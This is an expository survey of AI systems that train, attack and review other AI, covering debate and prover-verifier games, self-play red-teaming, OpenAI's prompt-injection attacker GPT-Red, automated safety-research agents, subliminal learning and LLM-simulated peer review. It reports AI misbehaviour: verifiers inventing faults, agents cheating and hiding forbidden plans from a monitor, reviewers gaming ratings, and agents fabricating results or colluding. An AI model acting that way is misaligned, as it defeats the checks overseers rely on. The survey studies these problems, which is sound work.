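If Alice's argument is unstable, she tends to lose even when it is correct. The game thus protects against false arguments but also rejects some true ones. Even with a stable argument, her guaranteed average payoff is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ when the argument has $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, it is 1/256, which may be hard to detect in noisy training. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the co-authors found and fixed it. The guarantee also requires the human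 verdict in the last round to be right.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

A model's solution can be correct and still be hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, train models to write solutions that a much smaller model can check. They repeat three kinds of training:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
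- A helpful prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A sneaky prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's convincing mistakes, much as the main agents in AlphaStar's league learned from exploiters. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Training the verifier and rewarding the provers both require outside knowledge of which solutions are correct.

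Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, so solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. But the sneaky prover became better at misleading people, who judged its solutions less accurately, so developers who use the method would need to keep that prover away from users.

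### DeepSeekMath-V2

Checking the final answer is not enough to grade a mathematical proof, since a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write and grade proofs in prose.

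A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If it used the right format, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ was its predicted grade and $s$ was the mathematicians' grade.

The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults that supposedly justified it. The developers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an accurate grade with invented faults earned little. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. But the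 meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to increase the meta-verifier's score, so some of the rise may be reward hacking.

The proof writer, also trained with GRPO, has to grade its own proof. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's grade. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the writer's own grade matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the self-criticism accurate. A writer that produces a fatally flawed proof and explains the flaw correctly can earn 0.24, but it gets nothing for calling the same proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Before this training, the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

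As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for mathematicians to find, and the developers gradually automated the grading. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported fault several times. A proof received the lowest grade the verifier had given it if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports behind that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof received full marks. The developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

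In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading completely. The developers report that its grades agreed well with mathematicians' grades. However, the verifier was learning from grades it had helped to produce. Repeated checks can catch errors that the verifier detects only occasionally, but not errors that it always misses.

For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones in up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs:

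| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for university students | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were high enough for gold medals, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. The 20 proofs that mathematicians accepted as complete had also passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model could usually identify the real faults in its proofs.

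## AI systems that train other AI systems to be safe

People often disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse. A question about poisonous mushrooms, for example, could come from a cook or from someone planning a murder. Developers first handled such cases by having people compare pairs of answers and pick the less harmful one.

### Written principles instead of human labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced Anthropic's method for using a model to train AI to be safe, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The model then trains on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, it compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in reinforcement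 learning from human feedback.

The method needed no human labels for harmfulness, though people still compared answers for helpfulness. Anthropic also wanted to be able to change the training objective by editing the principles, without collecting new labels each time. But the model grades answers by its own interpretation of each principle, so a wrong interpretation will reward the same mistake in thousands of answers.

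Developers still use AI feedback. At OpenAI, language models help check attacks during safety training (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It is harder to tell how much human labelling remains, because developers rarely publish their full training recipes.

### One model as attacker and defender

A model trained on a fixed list of harmful requests may learn to refuse those and still answer the same requests in different words. Developers therefore use red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, turn this search into a game called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides:

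1. The attacker receives a request. Half of the requests are harmful, and the others are harmless but similar in form, such as asking for a program that reads public government files instead of one that deletes them.
2. The attacker rewrites the request to disguise a harmful aim or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender answers the new version without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
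4. A separate model, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The reward has one part for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
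| Harmless | Harmless, useful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original aim of the request. Otherwise it could turn every harmless request into a harmful one, and the defender could do well by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible request safely. The defender scores below zero for a harmful answer and exactly zero for a bare refusal. It could refuse everything, so at equilibrium its average score must be at least zero. If any request drew a harmful answer, the attacker would do better by always sending that request, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

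The theorem covers only what the reward model counts as safe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. A model that refused every request would also count as safe, so tests have to include harmless requests. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model answered, and the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully, before and after training.

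| Model | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, made to look suspicious | Harmless, plainly worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, earlier safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

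The first four models became much safer and refused only a few more of the suspicious-looking requests. Some safety methods cause far more refusals. One that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison almost eliminated harmful answers from the Llama model, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the plainly worded harmless requests.

The disguised requests in the table come from the same collection as the training requests, so the results may overstate the improvement. Scores also improved on other collections, but less against attackers that adapt during a conversation. One such attack, planned by GPT-4o, succeeded against the 14B model 76% of the time before training and 66% after.

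Playing against a changing opponent helped both sides. A 14B defender gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the disguised requests after training on fixed attacks, and to 37.2% after self-play. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

Training on the game alone made the 14B model worse at ordinary conversation, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore added ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers, which raised the win rate to 38.1%. The resulting model was somewhat less safe than the one trained on the game alone, which had reduced harmful answers to 27.2%.

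### Self-play in OpenAI's safety training

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI described in July 2026. It was trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Most of its attacks are prompt injections, in which someone puts instructions into a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them.

In each game, the defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web for a user. GPT-Red can change one thing the defender reads, and it can test drafts on the defender before choosing its final attack. It earns a reward if the defender follows the attack's instructions. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot win by refusing to work.

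Early versions trained against a single defender and often settled on a narrow set of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, much as AlphaStar's league used many opponents. Attackers also learned to exploit the grading. In some of the simpler games, a program checked whether the defender had followed a rule, and attackers found innocent requests for which any normal answer technically broke it.

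OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

- On types of task and attack that they had left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh, in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- None of the attacks that people had written for that competition worked, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.

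GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the second result may be a poor guide to how it would handle other attackers. The third test used attacks written by people, but they had written them for older models. Neither test measures how well GPT-5.6 would resist a skilled person who could study it and adapt, as researchers did to find the weakness in KataGo's play.

### Agents that search for safety training methods

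In Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red, people designed the training method and the models provided the practice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents design the method too, as they report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which published it in August 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same programme that reduced some safety failures with little human help.

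The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct small models from other developers, with 2 to 7 billion weights. They worked on ten failures, one at a time:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of how it is worded |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data |
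| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked plainly |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
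| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent could choose any training method and create its own data or use public data, but it could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Before each attempt, it had to write a short paper explaining the method, and a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model.

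A separate program measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is a third but the geometric mean is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

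The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark was hidden from them, and the top-scoring method beat the original model on it for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A Claude model then invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with each model, and the trained models behaved better for almost every failure. This is evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and not just their benchmark scores, although the same Claude model also judged the conversations.

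The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them they fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it had so few test questions that it could usually detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### Comparing the agents with 28 researchers

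Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. These participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%.

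Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the scores. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also favours lucky methods. The geometric mean puts the human ideas at a further disadvantage, since an untested idea that misses one benchmark gets zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

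For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. This similarity suggests that repeated testing accounts for at least some of the agents' lead. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them.

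They also had a weaker model correct a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote around 2,400 training examples that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a combined safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used the same safety score to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% may overstate the improvement.

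A monitor and a second review identified cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan. A few attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

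These are only the attempts that the checks caught. The reviewer that confirmed them was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents did not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring. They limit their conclusions to failures that people already know how to measure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

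When one model writes training data for another, it can pass on more than the data appear to contain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls from lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment has four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. A model receives an instruction to love a certain animal. This is the teacher.
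2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else.
3. A copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these replies. It never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ran a version with 100,000 replies. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved cats did so in 42%. When the teacher had instructions to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39%. In this case, the students mostly picked up the topic of cats, not the teacher's attitude to them.

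Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. In their experiments, the student needed to start from the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes internally, in a particular direction. This shift slightly changes which random numbers the teacher writes. The student learns a similar shift by imitating those numbers, and that shift also affects its answers about animals. In a different model, the same direction would mean something else.

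Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the shift from the teacher but keeping the instruction. Students trained on the resulting numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When the researchers added the shift without any instruction, students picked up the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Suppose a little training moves the teacher's weights in some direction. If the student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights generally move partly in the same direction. The student therefore becomes a little more like the teacher on other subjects too.

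*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a single step and does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem's guarantee can fail once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the cat-loving teacher differs from the student only in its instructions.

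The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. With additions of different sizes, the share of answers that named a wolf ranged from 1% to 50%, compared with about 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. It usually weakened or vanished if the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training.

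### Why filtering the data is not enough

These limits make subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but filtering may still fail to stop it. A filter that looks for mentions of cats, or for harmful advice, will flag nothing in a list of numbers. The same problem can occur in ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students acquired a teacher's preference from its accurate paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference and by 18 when they contradicted it.

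*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that traits still passed to student models after researchers removed harmful actions from AI-written examples of agents at work. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each model in a chain learned from the outputs of the one before it, and a trait was still present in all three chains after ten generations.

Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), but shuffling the words of a useful text would also destroy the text. A developer can instead record which model wrote the data and test that model for unwanted traits before using the data. Generating the data with a model that has a different base from the model being trained should also reduce the risk, though the evidence on transfer between models is mixed.

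Other checks look for the hidden trait itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can detect and block such traits without making the student worse at its task. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student by examining how training had changed its weights.

Many self-training systems use copies of one base model, so they meet the main condition for subliminal learning. Self-RedTeam is one of them, but it trains all the model's weights and learns largely from rewards. The experiments on subliminal learning mostly trained students to imitate a teacher's text, and *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* leaves open whether traits would also be transmitted through reinforcement learning.

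## Simulating peer review with language models

Language models can also judge one another's work without any training when researchers give them roles to play. Peer review suits such experiments because it already has set roles and stages. At a typical machine-learning conference, about three researchers review each paper and its authors reply in a rebuttal. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, then weighs the reviews. Researchers can learn little from real records about how far one lazy reviewer or one famous author sways the outcome, because reviewers' motives are hidden and nobody can rerun a conference with a single reviewer changed.

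*AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) made such reruns possible by having GPT-4 play every role. The model's weights stay the same from run to run, and only the written description of each agent changes.

### Roles and stages in AgentReview

| Role | What the researchers can vary |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Commitment: responsible or irresponsible |
| Reviewer | Intention: benign or malicious |
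| Reviewer | Knowledge of the subject: good or poor |
| Area chair | Style: authoritarian (mostly ignores the reviewers), conformist (mostly follows them) or inclusive (combines their views with its own) |
| Author | Reputation: unknown to the reviewers, or known to be high |

A few sentences of instructions set each trait. The malicious reviewer's instructions, for example, describe its style as harsh and more often aimed at rejection than at helpful criticism. In the baseline, no agent has any of these traits. Each paper goes through five phases:

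1. Three reviewers read the paper separately, write reviews and rate it from 1 to 10.
2. The author answers each review.
3. The area chair leads a discussion, and the reviewers update their reviews and ratings.
4. The area chair writes a meta-review, which sums up the case for and against the paper.
5. The area chair accepts three or four papers from each batch of ten, to match a real acceptance rate of 32%.

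The papers were 523 real submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2020 to 2023, of which the conference had rejected 350. Jin and colleagues report that the runs produced more than 53,800 reviews, rebuttals and other documents and cost about $2,780 in total. When they changed one reviewer, they generated a new first review for that reviewer and reused the other two from the baseline.

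### One paper from review to verdict

One of the 523 submissions, *Image as Set of Points*, proposes treating a picture as a loose collection of points and sorting them into clusters. A simulated reviewer gave it 5 out of 10. The review praised the idea but criticized the paper for small gains over existing methods and for saying too little about speed and memory use.

The author agent agreed with nearly all the reviewers' criticisms and promised more experiments, clearer explanations and a section on limitations. The reviewers welcomed the promises but kept their ratings because they had no revised paper to read. In the meta-review, the area chair also gave the paper a 5, citing too little evidence and theory for a higher score.

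Jin and colleagues report that the simulated review overlaps heavily with a human review of the same paper. Both reviews praised the novelty and found the results good but not outstanding. The human reviewer also noticed that the method first divides the picture into regions, which gives structure to the supposedly loose points. The reviewer suspected that this step explained the good results, while the simulated review asked only for a clearer explanation of the regions. The real conference accepted the paper.

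### What changed the decisions

The table shows the share of accept-or-reject decisions that differed from the baseline after a single change.

| Change | Decisions that differed |
|---|---|
| One benign reviewer | 13% |
| One responsible reviewer | 27% |
| One irresponsible reviewer | 31% |
| One malicious reviewer | 37% |
| Inclusive area chair | 18% |
| Authoritarian area chair | 31% |
| No rebuttal or discussion | 14% |
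| No numerical ratings | 40% |

The abstract of *AgentReview* reports a 37.1% variation in decisions due to reviewers' biases, which matches the table row for one malicious reviewer. This is a large effect, because two unrelated sets of decisions that each accepted 32% of the papers would differ on only about 44% of them. However, it does not mean that bias explains 37.1% of the variation in real peer review.

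Some of the change in every row is probably chance. Adding a responsible reviewer altered 27% of the decisions, although it moved the average rating by less than 0.1. Most papers in the baseline had average ratings between 5 and 5.25, and the area chair had to choose three or four out of ten, so tiny differences could determine whether a paper was accepted. Running the unchanged baseline twice would show how many decisions differ by chance.

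The same caution applies to the result about famous authors. Jin and colleagues told reviewers that certain papers had renowned and highly accomplished authors, without revealing real names. When all three reviewers received this information for 10% of the papers, 27.7% of decisions changed, about as many as with one responsible reviewer.

Fame made much more difference to papers that ICLR had rejected than to those it had accepted. Of the rejected papers that were accepted in the simulated baseline or the new run, 36% were accepted in both when one reviewer knew the authors were famous. This overlap was 15% with two such reviewers and below 1% with three.

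To see whether bad reviewers influence good ones, Jin and colleagues compared the normal reviewers' average ratings before and after the discussion.

| Normal reviewers replaced | Change if the replacements are irresponsible | Change if they are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| One of three | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Two of three | −0.25 | −0.10 |

These shifts are small on a ten-point scale. One malicious reviewer lowered the panel's final average by 0.74 points, from 5.11 to 4.37, but 0.62 of that came from the malicious reviewer's own low mark. The introduction of *AgentReview* attributes the 0.25-point drop to biased reviewers, but its tables show that drop for irresponsible reviewers.

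With one irresponsible reviewer on the panel, the average updated review also shrank from 195.5 to 159 words. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that one reviewer's lack of effort spreads to the others. But the average includes the irresponsible reviewer, whose instructions mention a dislike of discussion. It would have fallen just as far if that reviewer had cut its text to 86 words and the others had not shortened theirs.

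Removing the rebuttal and the discussion had almost the smallest effect of all. Jin and colleagues suggest that reviewers stick to their first impressions (anchoring) or that rebuttals improve every paper's standing about equally. A third reason is that the simulated authors cannot run new experiments and can only promise them. A human author who answers a criticism with new results might persuade more reviewers.

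### What a simulation can support

In real peer review records, a famous author's paper may get better reviews because of the author's name or because the paper is better. AgentReview can keep the paper the same and change only what its simulated reviewers know about the authors, so any difference in the reviews beyond chance must come from that change.

The simulation by Jin and colleagues measures how GPT-4 behaves when told to act as a reviewer. If a model told to be harsh gives low marks, that mainly shows that it followed its instructions. Jin and colleagues connect their results to theories of human behaviour, such as conformity and deference to authority, but GPT-4's training text probably included descriptions of these theories, so the model may be imitating those descriptions.

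They showed individual simulated and real reviews side by side but did not otherwise compare the simulation's results with real ones, arguing that human reviewers vary too much for a direct comparison. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at NeurIPS 2021, another large conference, a second committee reversed 23% of decisions. But that figure could be used for a first test of the simulation, because two independent sets of realistic simulated reviewers should disagree about as often.

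A stronger test would compare the simulation with an experiment on people, such as one that hides authors' names from half the reviewers. If the simulation predicted the direction and rough size of the effect on new papers, researchers would have some reason to trust it on questions that nobody has tested on people. The prediction should also hold when the model or the wording of the prompt changes.

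A simulation's results can depend heavily on the model. Li and colleagues had agents write and review papers over ten rounds, and put some of them in "rings" of five whose members supported one another's papers. Agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fabricated results in fewer than 1% of their papers, while agents based on Qwen3.7-Flash did so in more than half, so at least one of these models must simulate human authors poorly.

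In both models, ring members treated outsiders worse than other reviewers did. When reviewers could unfairly mark down a rival's paper, DeepSeek ring members did so 75% of the time and other DeepSeek reviewers 12%. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 13%. Part of the gap remained when ring members were instructed to count only their own acceptances. The direction of the effect seems fairly robust in these two models, but its size differs too much between them to serve as an estimate for people.

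Simulations are more convincing when the result depends mainly on a conference's rules. Before a conference assigns papers, reviewers often bid for the ones they want to review, so a ring of colluding reviewers can try to get assigned each other's papers. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same artificial conference with honest and with colluding reviewers, and repeated one set-up three times to measure random variation. The share of papers a ring wanted to help that went to at least one of its members was under 30% with honest bids and over 70% with coordinated bids. This difference follows largely from how the assignment program weighs bids, so it requires fewer assumptions about human psychology than the scores that colluding agents then give.

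*AgentReview* found that discussion among AI reviewers reduced the spread of the baseline ratings by 27.2%. A panel of AI reviewers whose ratings converge in this way provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) warns that groups of agents may even amplify the social pressures found in human review.

### Reviewers that carry a rating

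AgentReview's reviewers have no track record, so careless work has no later consequences for them. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each reviewer a rating that carries over from round to round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the area chair and six reviewers: an expert, a harsh critic, an optimist, a consensus-seeking "harmonizer", a "skimmer" who makes little effort, and a "bluffer" who reads part of the paper and writes with great confidence.

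Each of the 30 rounds used two real ICLR 2025 submissions, with three randomly chosen reviewers per paper. The reviewers read one another's reviews and revised their own, and then the area chair made its decision and graded the reviews. The best reviewer gained 100 points and the worst lost 100. Unlike a true Elo rating, the score does not depend on the strength of the competition, so a reviewer earns no more for beating the expert than for beating the skimmer.

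The next table compares three versions of the simulation. Accuracy apparently means agreement with the conference's real decisions.

| Who sees the ratings | Accuracy | Share of good papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 77% | 44% |
| Area chair | 67% | 86% | 53% |
| Area chair and reviewers | 70% | 64% | 58% |

Each version had only 60 decisions, from 30 rounds of two papers. The rise from 55% to 67% amounts to about seven papers and could easily be luck, and the further rise to 70% is about two papers. The ratings separated more clearly. The expert's rating rose to the top when the area chair could see the ratings, and the skimmer's fell in all three versions.

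In the third version, the reviewers saw how their ratings had changed and could revise a short strategy note to try to raise them. The critic and the bluffer regained some of the points they had lost in the second version, mostly by changing their tone, confidence or what they commented on, without consistently writing better reviews.

This resembles reward hacking, although here the agents had been given the rating as their goal. The rating depends on which reviews the area chair prefers, and a review that only looks rigorous can be rated as highly as a rigorous one. The area chair also rejected more good papers in this version. Huang and colleagues think that human reviewers might also try to raise their ratings instead of reading more carefully, and suggest that hiding the ratings from reviewers may prevent this.

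### Reviewers with a memory of human reviews

*Generative Adversarial Reviews* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2024) derives its agents' personalities from real reviews, because short descriptions such as "critic" or "malicious" describe people crudely. Reviewers are anonymous, so each personality usually has to be inferred from a single review. A language model compares that review with a sample of others and picks the stricter one each time. If it picks the review in 14 of 20 comparisons, the strictness score is 0.7. The model is also given other reviews of the same paper, so that a fair reviewer of a bad paper is not scored as harsh. Similar comparisons measure traits such as tone and openness to new ideas.

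Each agent also has a memory of earlier papers and what human reviewers wrote about them. The system breaks a new paper into groups of related ideas, claims and evidence. The agent writes a first review, looks up human comments on similar claims and revises its text. A meta-reviewer agent then decides.

Bougie and Watanabe compared the results with real decisions using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Guessing would score 0.5, and the agents scored 0.68 on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2022. Replacing the meta-reviewer with a rule that accepts papers above a fixed rating raised this to 0.71. With the same rule, the score fell to 0.65 without the memory and to 0.63 with random personalities. Human comments and realistic personalities both seem to help, although each score has a margin of error of 0.03 or 0.04.

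Human evaluators also compared the agents' reviews with those of real reviewers. The agents ranked first, but the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths imply that an evaluator would prefer their review only about 51% of the time. Bougie and Watanabe published a later version of the work as *Generative Reviewer Agents* (2025). *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues for human assessments of this kind because peer review ultimately relies on human judgement.

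### Predicting decisions from a simulated debate

A simulated discussion can also be the input to another program. Li, Fan and colleagues describe one such system, ReViewGraph, in *Automatic Paper Reviewing with Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning over LLM-Simulated Reviewer-Author Debates*. Three reviewer agents criticise a paper, an author agent replies, and the reviewers reconsider. A language model then turns the debate into a graph, in which each opinion is a point and each link has a label such as "agree", "disagree", "clarify" or "compromise". A much smaller program learns from real ICLR decisions to predict from the graph whether a paper will be accepted.

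In one example, several reviewers politely raised related doubts about a paper's theory, and the author only promised to address them. ReViewGraph correctly predicted rejection, while some systems that ask a language model directly for a verdict predicted acceptance.

| Test papers | Accuracy of ReViewGraph | Accuracy of always predicting acceptance | Accuracy without reviewer–author links |
|---|---|---|---|
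| ICLR 2023 | 70.3% | 56.2% | 69.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | 66.1% | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 71.7% | 53.4% | 70.4% |

The system clearly learned something about which papers succeed, but little of that came from the exchange with the author. Deleting the links between reviewers' and authors' opinions lowered its score by at most 1.3 points, while deleting the node for the paper's title lowered it by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The predictor can do well even if the simulated author argues nothing like a real one, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the debate is realistic.

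## How reliable AI reviewers are on real and invented papers

AgentReview's simulated reviews had no consequences for the papers' authors. In autumn 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference, used AI reviews for papers still awaiting a decision. The conference had received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and had recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviewing. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review also received one clearly labelled AI review.

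### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked. A language model looked for faults in each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in turn. It could search the web for related work and run Python code to check calculations. The model then wrote a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. A second check looked for problems such as clues to the authors' identities, and a person inspected the serious cases. All the reviews were ready in less than a day. They cost less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated credits to cover this.

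The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The pilot therefore tested AI as a source of comments for people to weigh, which is easier than producing a score they can rely on.

Authors and committee members could then rate their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, the AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). The human reviews scored better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more, contained more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

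Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews, so comparing the average ratings partly means comparing two groups of respondents. Authors also favored the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did. Authors may have resented human reviewers who had just recommended rejecting their papers, whereas the AI reviews made no recommendation.

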